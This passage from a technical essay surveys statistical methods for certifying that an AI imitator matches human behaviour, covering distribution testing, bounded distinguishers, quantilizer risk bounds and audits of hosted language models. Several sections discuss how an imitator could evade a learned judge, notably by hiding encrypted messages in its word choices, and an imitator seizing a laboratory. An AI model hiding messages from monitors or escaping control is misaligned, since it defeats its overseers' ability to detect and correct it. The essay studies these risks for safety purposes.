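| Samples only | √n/ε² ≈ 10¹¹ | n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) ≈ 2×10¹³ |
| Exact probabilities from both sides | 1/ε = 10 | 1/ε = 10 |
| Samples from chosen pairs | √(log n)/ε² ≈ 650 | log⁶ n/ε²¹, no saving here |
| Samples from chosen sets, fixed in advance | log n/ε² ≈ 4,000 | log n/ε² ≈ 4,000 |
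| Samples from chosen sets, adaptive | 1/ε² = 100 | log log n/ε + 1/ε⁵ ≈ 10⁵ |
| Continuations of chosen beginnings | at most b/ε² = 6,000 | b/ε² = 6,000 |

### When a person answers the query

Canonne, Ron and Servedio motivate pair queries with a human expert who estimates which of two outcomes is more likely. They also cite experiments in which a scientist can restrict the results, for instance by growing cells under conditions that only some survive. In both cases, the distribution being tested describes something other than the person answering, whereas a certifier would be asking people about their own behaviour. A person's choice when offered only two options need not follow the distribution of their usual behaviour conditioned on those two options.

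Suppose a person replies "sure" 6% of the time and "of course" 4% of the time. A conditional sample from these two replies is "sure" with probability 60%. But someone who slightly prefers "sure" may pick it every time when shown both, and the certifier would then reject a perfect imitator. The worked example depends on telling 60% from 50%, so even a modest difference between what people choose and how they behave would invalidate it. The model also requires repeated answers to be independent, but a person who sees the same pair 200 times will remember their earlier answers.

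Rare and harmful replies are likely to be the worst case. If the person would almost never say either option, they have to imagine a situation in which they would say one. They may refuse, or pick the less harmful option, and neither response reveals the ratio of the two tiny probabilities.

Large sets are impractical because nobody can read a list of a trillion permitted replies. In 2024, Adar and colleagues called conditioning on arbitrary sets "not realistic", because anyone who can restrict a distribution to any set probably already has an explicit description of it.

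A certifier can always get true conditional samples by collecting ordinary replies and discarding those outside the set S. Each conditional sample then takes 1/H(S) records on average. For a pair of replies in the running example, that is about 6×10¹⁷ records, which cancels the saving from conditional sampling. Stock phrases need far fewer records, so the certifier could use them to check whether a person's choices match their behaviour. A match would be some evidence that choices can also be trusted for rarer replies, but the certifier couldn't collect enough records to confirm this.

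### Help from an untrusted party

The certifier might instead get help from someone with more data, such as the company that built the imitator. The company has an interest in the result, so the certifier can't rely on its word alone. Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, introduced a model for this situation, in which a prover who knows the distribution tries to convince a tester who has only samples that a claim about the distribution is true. If the claim is true, some honest prover must be able to convince the tester with probability at least 2/3. If the distribution is far from satisfying the claim, no prover may succeed with probability above 1/3.

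A prover can help with tolerant testing by sending the certifier a complete description of H. The certifier computes the TV distance between this description and M, which takes no samples. If the distance is at most 0.05, the certifier runs an ordinary identity test of the human replies against the description. A human more than 0.1 from M would be more than 0.05 from the description, so about 4×10¹¹ replies are enough, instead of at least 7×10¹⁷. Chiesa and Gur show that the same approach reduces the number of samples needed to test any property to about √n, with a message somewhat longer than n. Later protocols need much shorter messages for properties that don't depend on the names of the outcomes. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) gives entropy and the number of outcomes in use as examples where a prover reduces the tester's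 samples from nearly n to about √n.

All of this assumes that an honest prover knows H. Neither the company nor the person being imitated knows the probabilities of 2⁶⁰ replies, although a company can know its own data set in full.

Even a prover who knew H couldn't reduce the number of samples the certifier needs to test whether H is uniform. Suppose a protocol with such a prover used fewer than the roughly √n/ε² samples that testing without a prover requires. When the claim is true, H is the uniform distribution, so the certifier already knows everything an honest prover would know and can generate the prover's messages itself. If H is uniform, the certifier accepts as often as it would with a real honest prover. If H is far from uniform, the generated messages are one strategy a dishonest prover could have used, and the protocol must resist every such strategy. The certifier would therefore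 have a valid test without a prover that uses too few samples, which contradicts the lower bound.

The argument works for any known M, since the claim "H equals M" also leaves only one possible H. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification of Statistical Properties* that adding provers doesn't help with uniformity either.

A prover can do more if the tester also has conditional access. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) shows that testing some properties that don't depend on the outcomes' names can take at least n^(1/3) samples, about a million here, with pair queries alone. With a prover, a number of queries that grows only as a power of log n is enough for all such properties. Pair queries measure only ratios of probabilities, so comparing replies a person has given can't distinguish someone who uses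 2¹⁵ replies equally often from someone who uses 2³⁰ equally often. A dishonest prover could exploit this by misstating all the probabilities by the same factor. In the paper's protocol, the tester prevents this by verifying the probabilities of a few reference outcomes. The human would still have to answer the pair queries.

Proving that two distributions differ is far easier. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues show that a prover can convince a tester that a distribution is far from uniform while the tester draws a number of samples that doesn't grow with n. A guessing game shows how such a proof can work. The certifier secretly tosses a coin to choose between a human reply and one from M, shows the prover the reply, and asks which it is. If H equals M, any prover is right half the time. If TV is 0.5, a prover who knows both distributions can be right 75% of the time. Suppose the certifier plays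 20 rounds, using about ten human replies, and is convinced by at least 13 correct answers. The prover then convinces the certifier about 90% of the time if TV is 0.5, and 13% of the time if the distributions are equal.

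## Testing only against a limited class of distinguishers

Instead of asking for stronger access, a certifier can settle for a weaker guarantee. Total variation distance (TV) takes every possible event into account, and most events are arbitrary lists of replies that nobody would have a reason to check. Suppose that only the events in a fixed collection F count. Each event in F corresponds to a distinguisher, a function f that answers "yes" or "no" for any reply. Let H(f) and M(f) be the probabilities that f answers "yes" to a human reply and to an imitator's reply. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, call the largest difference the fooling distance:

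dist_F(H, M) = max over f in F of |H(f) − M(f)|

If F contains every yes-or-no function, this distance is TV. With a smaller F, two different distributions can be at distance zero. For example, if every f in F depends only on the length of a reply, an imitator whose replies have the right distribution of lengths will pass, whatever the replies contain.

### Sample size depends on F, not on n

The certifier computes the fraction of recorded human replies on which each f outputs "yes", compares it with M(f), and rejects if the two differ by more than ε/2 for any f in F. This test works if the records give a good estimate of H(f) for every f in F at once. The number of records this takes depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F, which is the largest d for which there are d replies on which the distinguishers in F produce all 2^d patterns of "yes" and "no".

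Suppose F consists of the rules "the reply has more than t letters", for every t. For any single reply, some rule accepts it and another rejects it, but no rule accepts a reply of 20 letters and rejects one of 30, so d is 1. If the rules are instead "between s and t letters", d is 2. These rules can split two replies of different lengths in every way, but none can accept the shortest and longest of three replies and reject the one in between. If F contains a rule for every set of replies, d is n.

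Bun and colleagues show that on the order of d/ε² human replies are enough. The number of possible replies doesn't appear in the formula. For a finite F, standard bounds give a figure with explicit constants:

m = (2/ε²) · ln(6|F|)

At ε = 0.1, a million records are enough for a class F of e⁵⁰⁰⁰/6 distinguishers. That is more than the number of computer programs of up to 900 bytes, so the certifier could test against all those programs at once.

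The distinguishers can also be circuits. In the running example, a reply is a string of 60 bits. A circuit with 1,000 gates, each combining two earlier bits, takes about 24,100 bits to describe. Testing against all such circuits therefore takes about 3.3 million human replies, compared with 10¹¹ for TV. Doubling the reply to twelve words raises the number of replies needed by less than 1% for the circuits, but multiplies it by a billion for TV. Bun and colleagues state that, in general, if the permitted circuit size grows as a fixed polynomial in the length of the reply, the number of samples also grows only polynomially.

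If M's probabilities aren't available, the certifier can estimate each M(f) from about as many of the imitator's replies as it has records. The test measures the distance itself, so it can also tolerate small errors in the imitator. Telling a fooling distance of 0.05 from 0.1 takes only about four times as many records as testing without this tolerance, whereas the same kind of tolerance raised the requirement for TV from 10¹¹ records to at least 7×10¹⁷.

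The certifier gives up any guarantee about events outside F. Consider again the person who uses a random half of the 2⁶⁰ replies, and an M that is uniform over all of them, so that the TV between the two is 0.5. For almost every choice of the half, no circuit with 1,000 gates answers "yes" to this person and to M with probabilities that differ by more than 2×10⁻⁷. The certifier would therefore accept M, as the weaker guarantee allows.

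The choice of F therefore affects both how many samples the test needs and which differences it can detect. *Graph-based Discriminators* (Livni and Mansour, 2019) compares two extremes. If F contains all sets of outcomes, the distance is TV and this method takes on the order of n samples. If F contains only single outcomes, few samples are enough, but the distance can be as small as about 1/n when TV is large. The paper also shows that there is a single yes-or-no question about pairs of outcomes that can reveal differences missed by tests that examine one outcome at a time. For any F made up of such tests and with bounded VC dimension, some two distributions are nearly indistinguishable using F, but the probability of a yes to the pair question differs between them by at least 1/4. If harm depends on how two replies combine, F has to be defined over pairs.

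### When M makes the test easier

The VC bound holds for every M, so it can be far too pessimistic for a particular one. Bun and colleagues give a second bound that uses the Rademacher complexity of F under M. To compute it, we draw m replies from M, label each +1 or −1 by a coin flip, and find the f in F whose answers most consistently match or contradict the labels. The complexity R_m is the average strength of this relationship, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect one. Since the labels are random, a high value means that F is flexible enough to fit noise.

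If R_m is at most ε/16, about m samples, plus a term of order 1/ε², are enough. If R_m is above 4ε, every tester needs on the order of √m samples. The proof of this lower bound splits m replies from M at random into two halves. Because F can fit random labels, some f in F distinguishes the halves, so a human who gives only the replies in one half is usually far from M. But with fewer than about √m records, this human probably repeats no reply, and the records look like fresh replies from M.

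The upper bound is roughly the square of the lower bound, and no formula based on R_m alone could make them match. When M is uniform and F contains every event, the lower bound is about √n and the upper bound is about n/ε². The number of samples actually needed is about √n/ε², which is closer to the lower bound. But Bun and colleagues point to classes of VC dimension about d for which a tester that must work for every M needs on the order of d samples, so for these classes the upper bound is nearly right.

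### Finding the distinguisher

These figures count human replies, not computing time. The test above goes through every f in F, and there are about 2²⁴¹⁰⁰ circuits with 1,000 gates, too many for any computer to check one by one.

In practice, the certifier would train a classifier. Bun and colleagues show that this is the same problem. Mix human and imitator replies in equal numbers and ask each f to say which is which. The lowest error rate in F is

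½ · (1 − dist_F(H, M))

so at a fooling distance of 0.1, the best distinguisher is wrong 45% of the time. If training produces a classifier that is reliably right more often than chance on fresh replies, the certifier can reject M. If it doesn't, either F contains no good distinguisher or the training failed to find one. For some simple classes, such as small decision trees when M is uniform, there are learning algorithms with a guarantee that rules out the second possibility. Nobody has such a guarantee for neural networks in general.

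There is some reason to expect that ordinary training already makes the fooling distance small. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) studies language models that learn only to predict the next token. Its distinguishers are recurrent neural networks of limited size that see the text so far and the next k tokens. Suppose such a distinguisher has an advantage of α, meaning that it says "yes" to the model's continuations more often than to real ones by α on average. Then making the continuations it says "yes" to less likely reduces the model's average loss per token by at least α²/(4k). A slightly larger network can include this correction. So if a developer trains a slightly larger model and the loss falls by less than this, the developer can conclude, without searching for distinguishers, that none with advantage α existed for the original model.

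The theorem assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss for each model size, measured on the true distribution rather than on a finite set of records. Model size grows only polynomially in k and 1/ε, but the bound on running time grows exponentially in k²/ε². The result is more useful for explaining why models can produce coherent passages than for certifying any particular model.

### What a quantilizer gains

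Suppose the hidden cost c(a) of each action lies between 0 and 1, and let w(a) be the share of the action's probability that the quantilizer keeps: 1 for actions in M's top fraction q, 0 for those below it, and something in between for an action at the cutoff. The quantilizer takes action a with probability M(a)·w(a)/q. Let g(a) = w(a)·c(a), which is the cost restricted to the selected actions. If g is in F and the fooling distance is at most ε, then M's average of g exceeds the human's by at most ε, and the human's average of g is at most k. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore

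M(g)/q ≤ (H(g) + ε)/q ≤ (k + ε)/q

Bun and colleagues' distinguishers output only "yes" or "no", while g can take any value between 0 and 1. It is enough for F to contain, for each threshold t, the event that g exceeds t, because averaging the probabilities of these events over t gives the average of g.

This bound has the same form as the one from TV, but the certifier only has to establish closeness against F. The certifier also doesn't need to know which function in F is the cost, whereas a judge of M's output would. The designers only have to believe that the cost is simple enough to be in F.

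That is still a strong assumption. A circuit with 1,000 gates can't recognise English, let alone predict what a reader will do with a reply. If F contains all neural networks with a billion 16-bit weights, the formula requires about 2×10¹² human replies at ε = 0.1, which is more than a TV test needs for six-word replies. The certifier could instead start with a network trained on other data and form F by varying only 1,000 of its weights. This requires about two million replies, but it assumes that the network already represents whatever makes an action harmful.

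As with TV, the guarantee is useful only if ε is far below q, because the bound reaches the largest possible cost once ε equals q. In the disaster example, a test with ε = 0.01 can accept the imitator even if F contains a function that picks out exactly the disastrous action. The 0.01-quantilizer needs an ε of about 10⁻⁹, and testing at that ε against circuits with 1,000 gates takes about 3×10²² human replies.

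### Relative error for rare events

Many of these samples are needed because the test requires the same absolute accuracy on every event, even though the counts of rare events vary much less. A test can use fewer samples by checking the ratio of an event's two probabilities instead of their difference.

Let Ĥ(f) be the share of the m human records to which f says "yes", and let λ = ln(3|F|). The certifier accepts if every f in F satisfies

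M(f) ≤ 2·Ĥ(f) + 8λ/m

Two standard Chernoff bounds show why this works. If an event has an expected count of μ, the actual count is at most μ/2 with probability at most e^(−μ/8), and at least 2μ with probability at most e^(−μ/3).

1. Suppose H equals M. An event with M(f) below 8λ/m satisfies the condition automatically. Any other event has an expected count of at least 8λ, so it violates the condition with probability at most e^(−λ) = 1/(3|F|). Adding this up over F, a perfect imitator passes with probability at least 2/3.
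2. With probability at least 2/3, no event in F has a recorded frequency above 2·H(f) + 6λ/m. If M then passes the test, every f in F satisfies M(f) ≤ 4·H(f) + 20λ/m.

This is the approximate ratio bound with r = 4 and δ = 20λ/m, restricted to F. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most (4k + δ)/q, under the same assumption about g. The number of records grows with 1/δ instead of 1/ε². The test also ignores anything M does too rarely, but this doesn't make a quantilizer unsafe.

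With a million records and a class F of 1,000 functions, the first test can establish an ε of about 0.004, which guarantees an expected loss of at most 42% of the maximum. The second can establish a δ of about 0.00016, which lowers that bound to about 1.6%. In the disaster example, if one of the 1,000 functions identifies the disastrous action, the second test almost certainly rejects the imitator, while the first would probably accept it.

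| What F contains | ε = 0.1 | ε = 10⁻⁹ | r = 4, δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function | 400 | 4×10¹⁸ | 2×10¹⁰ |
| 1,000 functions | 2,000 | 2×10¹⁹ | 2×10¹¹ |
| Circuits with 1,000 gates | 3×10⁶ | 3×10²² | 3×10¹⁴ |
| Networks with a billion weights | 2×10¹² | 2×10²⁸ | 2×10²⁰ |
| Every event, M uniform and known | 10¹¹ | 10²⁷ | 4×10¹⁹ (r = 1.5) |

The last row comes from tests that count repeats, which is how it can be lower than the row above it.

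A theorem from number theory also applies to the quantilizer's output. *New Proofs of the Green-Tao-Ziegler Dense Model Theorem* (2008) considers a set R that a class of functions can't distinguish from the whole space, and a subset D that makes up a fraction δ of R. By the theorem, some subset making up the same fraction of the whole space is indistinguishable from D by these functions, to within ε/δ. According to *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023), a result of this kind was a crucial part of Green and Tao's proof that the primes contain arbitrarily long evenly spaced sequences. In our case, H replaces the whole space, M replaces R, and the quantilizer's top fraction q replaces D. If M passes a test against products of several functions from F, then the functions in F can't distinguish the quantilizer, to within ε/q, from an agent that gives every action at most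 1/q times its human probability. The bound on expected cost has the same division by q.

### A judge that learns

Researchers in AI alignment also came to the idea of limited distinguishers, because they wanted a standard for when a simulation of a person is good enough to trust. In the comments on *Faithful simulation*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, Paul Christiano suggested that a learning system about as capable as the modeller should have difficulty telling the model from the real system by its behaviour. F would then be whatever such a system can learn to detect.

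Christiano turned this into a game in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A human and an imitator each produce an action for the same task, and a judge guesses which is which. The judge receives 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, and the imitator receives the opposite. The human always completes the task, but tries to do it in a way the imitator could copy. None of these rewards depend on what happens in the outside world, and Christiano argued that this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. A human would almost never choose a catastrophic action, so a judge able to recognise one could use it to identify the imitator, and the imitator would learn to avoid such actions.

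The incentive is weak when the action is rare. An imitator that takes a recognisable disastrous action once in a thousand rounds loses about 0.001 per round on average, and training may not reduce so small a loss. A 0.01-quantilizer can then raise the action's probability from 0.1% to 10%. Christiano also proposed rejecting any action that the judge attributes to the imitator. This would help more, because the judge could block the action when it occurs, even if nobody had measured how often it happens.

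Christiano and Jessica Taylor also discussed a version for quantilizers in which the judge bets at uneven odds. With q = 0.01, for example, the judge wins 1 when it correctly says "agent" and loses 100 when it says "agent" but the action was the human's. It can then profit only from events that the agent causes more than 100 times as often as the human does. If no judge can profit, the agent satisfies the quantilizer's cap on every event the judges can recognise. Christiano pointed out that this protects only against costs that a system can learn. The division by q also remains, since a judge needs many human samples before it can safely risk 100 to win 1.

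Taylor used indistinguishability to argue that an imitator of a cooperative person would be safe. If the person could take over the laboratory by force but never does, a judge wouldn't need to be very clever to see that they probably wouldn't do so in a new situation either. If the imitator did take over, the judge could tell it apart from the person. Taylor acknowledged that the argument needs some reason to think the judge's knowledge will carry over to new situations, and that subtler ways of taking control would be harder to recognise. In those cases, the judge might need to see the imitator's internal states as well as its actions.

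Christiano guessed that Eliezer Yudkowsky would consider it "way too hard to count on" a distinguisher learning to detect the relevant differences. Yudkowsky (2016), in *The key property we want*, replied that he found the approach promising, but listed ways it might fail. Tests of small parts of a simulated brain could miss tiny errors that together make schizophrenia 80% likely. An equally capable judge might also always be able to spot the simulation, so the test would reject good and bad simulations alike.

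Later in the Arbital thread, Christiano raised the opposite problem, that a judge may be unable to recognise a bad simulation. His example was a hidden message. Suppose an imitator encrypts instructions and encodes them in its choice between "sure" and "of course", so that its choices look as random as a person's. A circuit with the key built in could expose the message, and if F contains that circuit, a moderate number of human replies would be enough in principle. But a judge that learns from examples would fail even with enough replies, because finding the circuit means finding the key, which takes too much computation.

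By 2018, Yudkowsky's doubts were stronger. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. But he argued that if we know only that a human judge can't tell them apart, we have no guarantee against harmful properties that a human can't detect. A more capable artificial judge would have to be at least as intelligent as the imitator, and someone would first have to establish that the judge was trustworthy.

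He also estimated the number of samples. Suppose one of a million candidate predictors puts a millionth of its probability on corrupted messages. Each comparison with a real human reduces its odds against an honest predictor by a factor of only 1 − 10⁻⁶, so ruling out every bad candidate takes about ln|F|/δ ≈ 14 million samples, where |F| is the number of candidates and δ is the probability of a corrupted message. Christiano replied that under plausible assumptions a constant number of samples per bad predictor should be enough, but he didn't say how.

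Both men agreed the proposal was far from finished. The bounds above support Yudkowsky on the central point, since two distributions can be close against F and still differ on a cost function outside F. They also support Christiano's hope that a certifier can check a huge number of possible differences with a practical number of samples, provided the differences are common.

### Tests of deployed language models

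Companies that host language models sometimes change them without telling users, for instance by storing the weights less precisely to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that compares a company's output with the original model's. Tests that count exact repeats failed at this, because small samples of long text may contain no repeats.

Their best test counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. It rejects if two texts from the same source agree noticeably more often than two texts from different sources. In effect, it compares how often each token occurs at each position, so F is a small class. The test can't detect differences in how tokens combine. If a person says "turn left" and "go right" equally often, and an imitator says "turn right" and "go left" equally often, the test can't distinguish them.

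Gao and colleagues used 25 Wikipedia passages as prompts and had each model continue them for up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test detected reduced precision or a hidden watermark in a median of 77.4% of trials, with a 5% false-alarm rate. It did much worse when the weights had 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the models Meta had released.

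Later tests use the original model's probabilities. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each of a service's replies against many replies from a local copy of the model. If the service and the copy match, every rank is equally likely. *DiFR* (2025) checks output against a copy that uses the same random seed, but a person has no equivalent of a random seed.

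*API-TAIL* (2026) considers a service that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. If it does this for 10% of them, TV is at most 0.1, as in the running example. Honest services also vary, because they use different settings. TokenRhythm Technologies, the company behind the paper, adjusted Gao's test and the rank test to allow for this variation. In the two main trials with short replies, neither adjusted test detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests, while the company's own method detected it 33% and 89% of the time. With longer replies the company's method detected it 69% and 100% of the time, although it never detected one substitute model. A certifier who allowed for a person's ordinary variation from day to day could expect a similar loss of power.

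The method first adjusts for the overall randomness of a service's replies, then counts the replies that are still very unlikely under the original model. A certifier could apply it to human replies, with the imitator M as the known model. This would reveal things that the person says and M almost never does, but it would miss the opposite error, which is the one in the disaster example.

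## Assuming structure in human behaviour instead of testing for it

The lower bounds for TV are so high because the certifier has to allow for every possible human, including one who uses a random half of the 2⁶⁰ replies. No real person talks like that, because people follow grammar, have habits, and answer similar questions in similar ways. A certifier who assumes this kind of regularity can rule out the hard cases and use far fewer records, but the certificate then depends on the assumption being true.

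### Comparing a few words at a time

A Bayesian network describes a distribution over several variables by listing each variable's parents, the few other variables it depends on directly. In a simple network for six-word replies, each word's only parent is the word before it. Once we know the fifth word, also knowing the first four doesn't help us predict the sixth. *Square Hellinger Subadditivity for Bayesian Networks and its Applications to Identity Testing* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2016) shows that if two such networks with the same parents differ overall, they must also differ noticeably on some variable taken together with its parents. So the certifier only has to compare first words and neighbouring pairs of words. There are about a million possible pairs at each position, compared with 10¹⁸ possible replies.

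Their proof measures differences by the squared Hellinger distance:

D²(H, M) = Σ (√H(a) − √M(a))²

This ranges from 0 to 2, and Daskalakis and Pan use half of it. TV is at most D, so if TV is ε, D² is at least ε². Daskalakis and Pan prove that D² for whole replies is at most the sum of D² over the local pieces, so with six pieces, at least one has a D² of ε²/6 or more. A similar argument using TV guarantees only that some piece has a TV of at least ε/12. The number of samples needed to detect this grows with the square of the reply's length, while with D² it grows only in proportion to the length.

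Suppose M is known, a reply has T words, each position has s possible words, and each word has at most d parents. Using the test for Hellinger distance from Daskalakis and colleagues on every piece takes on the order of

T·s^((d+1)/2)/ε²

human replies, up to a logarithmic factor, because the same records serve for all the pieces. With one parent per word, the running example needs about 600,000 replies instead of 10¹¹, so the certifier's million records might be enough. Doubling the length of the reply doubles this number, whereas without the assumption it multiplies the number by a billion. Each extra parent multiplies it by 32. With five parents the network can describe any distribution over six-word replies, and the saving is gone.

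The method works best when each variable has few possible values. A survey with 60 yes-or-no questions also has 2⁶⁰ possible outcomes, and at ε = 0.1 it takes the following numbers of samples, without constants and logarithms:

| Assumption about the 60 answers | Access to M | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Samples | 2×10¹³ |
| None | Known | 10¹¹ |
| H and M are trees, possibly different ones | Samples | 1.4×10⁵ |
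| H and M share an unknown network with one parent each | Samples | 2×10⁴ |
| All answers are independent | Known | 800 |

In a tree, each answer depends directly on at most one other. Daskalakis and Pan show that two trees can always be divided together into pieces of at most six variables, even when the trees differ.

### What it would take to check the assumption

Real sentences don't fit the simple network. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the sixth word, "are", depends on the second, "keys". The imitator has to fit the network too, but in an ordinary language model every word can depend on all the earlier ones.

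If the assumption is false, the local test can miss a large difference. Suppose the 1,024 words are numbered 1 to 1,024, and a person gives only replies whose six numbers have an even sum, each equally often. Any five words of the reply are then uniform and independent, so every local comparison with a uniform M shows no difference. But the person never gives the replies with an odd sum, which are half of all possible replies, so TV is 1/2.

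Testing first whether the human fits the network would take about as many records as testing the imitator without that assumption. The test would have to accept everyone who fits the network and reject anyone about ε away from all such people. A person who gives every reply equally often fits the network, so the test would have to accept that person. It would also have to reject almost all of Paninski's tilted humans, because describing one of them takes 2⁵⁹ coin flips and a network with one parent per word has only about five million adjustable numbers, too few to come close to most of them. Telling the person who gives every reply equally often from the tilted humans takes at least 1.6×10¹⁰ records at ε = 0.1, as before.

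The same reasoning applies to any class of distributions that includes the uniform one and has far fewer parameters than there are outcomes. A certifier can still test for particular violations, such as the third word depending on the first even when the second is known. But the belief that there are no other violations has to come from knowledge of how people produce text.

### Learning from a class that contains the human

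A certifier can also rely on how the developers trained the imitator. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study imitation by maximum likelihood, which is also how developers train language models on text. A policy is a rule that gives a distribution over replies for each prompt. The developers start with a finite class Π of policies and choose the one that gives the m recorded demonstrations the highest probability. The central assumption, called realizability, is that the human's own policy is in Π. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy M then satisfies

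D²(H, M) ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/m

The number of possible replies doesn't appear, and the bound holds even if the human answers at random. The bound follows in four steps:

1. Take any policy P in Π. The average of √(P(a)/H(a)) over human replies a is Σ √(P(a)·H(a)), which equals 1 − D²/2, where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between P and H.
2. For m independent demonstrations, these factors multiply, and the average of the product is at most e^(−mD²/2).
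3. P can fit the records at least as well as the human's own policy only if the product is at least 1. This happens with probability at most e^(−mD²/2).
4. Adding this up over all the policies that are too far from H gives at most |Π|·e^(−mD²/2), which equals δ when D² is 2·log(|Π|/δ)/m.

Realizability is needed in the third step. If the human's policy isn't in Π, the winning policy only has to beat other wrong ones.

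### From Hellinger distance to rare events

A small D² limits how often M can do something that the human rarely does. Let B be any event, such as "the reply causes a disaster". We can treat the square roots of the probabilities of the replies in B as the coordinates of two vectors, one for M and one for H. Their lengths are √M(B) and √H(B), and the distance between them is at most D. By the triangle inequality,

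√M(B) ≤ √H(B) + D

Squaring both sides, and using the fact that (x + y)² is at most 2x² + 2y², gives

M(B) ≤ 2·H(B) + 2·D²(H, M)

This is an approximate ratio bound with r = 2 and an additive term of 2D², and it holds for every event at once.

Squared Hellinger distance, D², works well here because it gives almost full weight to new behaviour and little weight to small relative differences, which hardly affect a quantilizer. In the disaster example, the human takes the disastrous action with probability 10⁻⁹ and the imitator with probability 10⁻³, which contributes about 0.001 to D², as much as it contributes to TV. If the human instead gives half of the replies 20% more often than M does and the rest 20% less often, TV is 0.1 but D² is only about 0.01.

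A 0.01-quantilizer multiplies M's probabilities by at most 100, so it causes B with probability at most 200·H(B) + 200·D². Suppose the designers will tolerate an added risk of 10⁻⁶ beyond the first term. D² then has to be at most 5×10⁻⁹. If log|Π| is 10⁴ and D² is about log|Π|/m, this takes

m ≈ 10⁴/(5×10⁻⁹) = 2×10¹²

demonstrations. The factor of 2 in the theorem raises this to 4×10¹². With a million demonstrations, the theorem guarantees only that D² is below about 0.02, and the quantilizer's bound exceeds 1.

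Two trillion is still far fewer than the alternatives would need. Bounding TV by D to reach a TV of 10⁻⁸ would take 10²⁰ demonstrations from the same class. Without assuming a class, the repeat-counting test for an approximate ratio bound would take about 4×10¹⁸ human replies when M is uniform. The demonstrations can also come from many prompts, because one policy covers them all. A million people could supply the demonstrations with two million replies each, although H would then describe the group and not any one person.

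But a class with log|Π| = 10⁴ is small, corresponding to networks with about 900 weights of 16 bits each. For a billion such weights, log|Π| is about 10¹⁰ and the same guarantee takes 2×10¹⁸ demonstrations. Large networks often learn from far less data than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

### What realizability leaves unsolved

Rare actions remain a problem even when the class contains only two policies. Suppose the two are identical except that the first takes a disastrous action with probability 10⁻⁸ and the second never does. If the human follows the second policy, choosing the first by mistake would add a risk of up to 10⁻⁶ after quantilizing. Telling them apart still takes on the order of 10⁸ demonstrations. Foster and colleagues also use a class of two policies to prove that their error bound for experts who never randomize can't shrink faster than 1/m, even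 if the learner can ask the expert for advice while it acts.

The assumption also has to be very accurate. M is always in Π, so it can't be closer to the human than the closest policy in Π. If that policy makes half of the replies 2% too common and half 2% too rare, D² is about 10⁻⁴, which is 20,000 times what the example allows. The quantilizer might still be safe, since a 2% error in each probability does little harm, but the bound no longer proves it.

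A class big enough to contain every human would avoid the assumption, but then the number of outcomes matters again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that assume nothing about how behaviour in one situation relates to behaviour in another. It proves that their worst-case error is at least proportional to the number of situations divided by the number of demonstrations. This holds even if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and even if the learner can ask what the expert would do. A learner has no information about situations it has never visited. In the running example, each of the 2⁵⁰ possible five-word beginnings would be a separate situation.

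The bound on D² is also an average over prompts. If a prompt makes up a millionth of the training distribution, D² for that prompt can be a million times the average. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare prompts, where unusual behaviour may be most dangerous.

Longer replies are less of a problem. The next-word ratios could multiply over a long text, but the bound on D² applies to the whole reply. If the same parameters govern every word, |Π| doesn't grow with length, so the bound stays the same. Foster and colleagues tested this by training imitators of a simulated walking robot and an Atari game player. The imitators' shortfall did not grow with episode length.

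### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* also relies on realizability, but it keeps many candidate models of the human instead of choosing one. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, and hands the decision to the human with the remaining probability. The paper deals with a world that never resets, where a single mistake can change everything that follows and there is no separate training period.

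A parameter α determines which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by weight, which is their prior probability updated on the records. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, the probability that it is never dropped is at least 1 − α/w. With w = 0.001 and α = 10⁻⁵, this probability is at least 99%.

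While the true model is on the list, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. But when the imitator asks, the human acts, which adds to the action's total probability. In the earlier example, the imitator says "no" with probability 0.4 and asks with probability 0.1. If the human says "no" 40% of the time, the total probability of "no" is 0.44, or 1.1 times the human's. If the imitator asks with probability θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely. Since θ is at most 1, this is a ratio bound with r of at most 2 for a single choice.

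Over a long run these factors multiply, and the guarantee becomes much weaker. The paper proves that an event that is unlikely enough when the human acts remains unlikely when the imitator acts. If the event has probability p under the human, its probability over t steps while the true model stays on the list is at most about

t²·s/(log(1/p))³, where s = |A|·(24/w + 12)/α³

and |A| is the number of available actions. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, s is about 5×10⁸. Even for one step, the bound is below 1 only if p is less than roughly 10⁻³⁵⁰. The theorem therefore shows that the risk falls to zero along with p, but gives no useful number for a one-in-a-billion disaster. It also needs no limit on how bad the event can be. The paper argues that this matters because people may keep the worst events extremely rare for good reason.

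The imitator did much better in a small simulation. It had to learn how an employee of a travel agency chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million candidate models. A client would quit once the recommendations clearly no longer matched their tastes. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem guarantees only that the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is at most about 2×10⁵⁰, so it doesn't explain why the imitator asked so rarely.

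### How much weight the true model starts with

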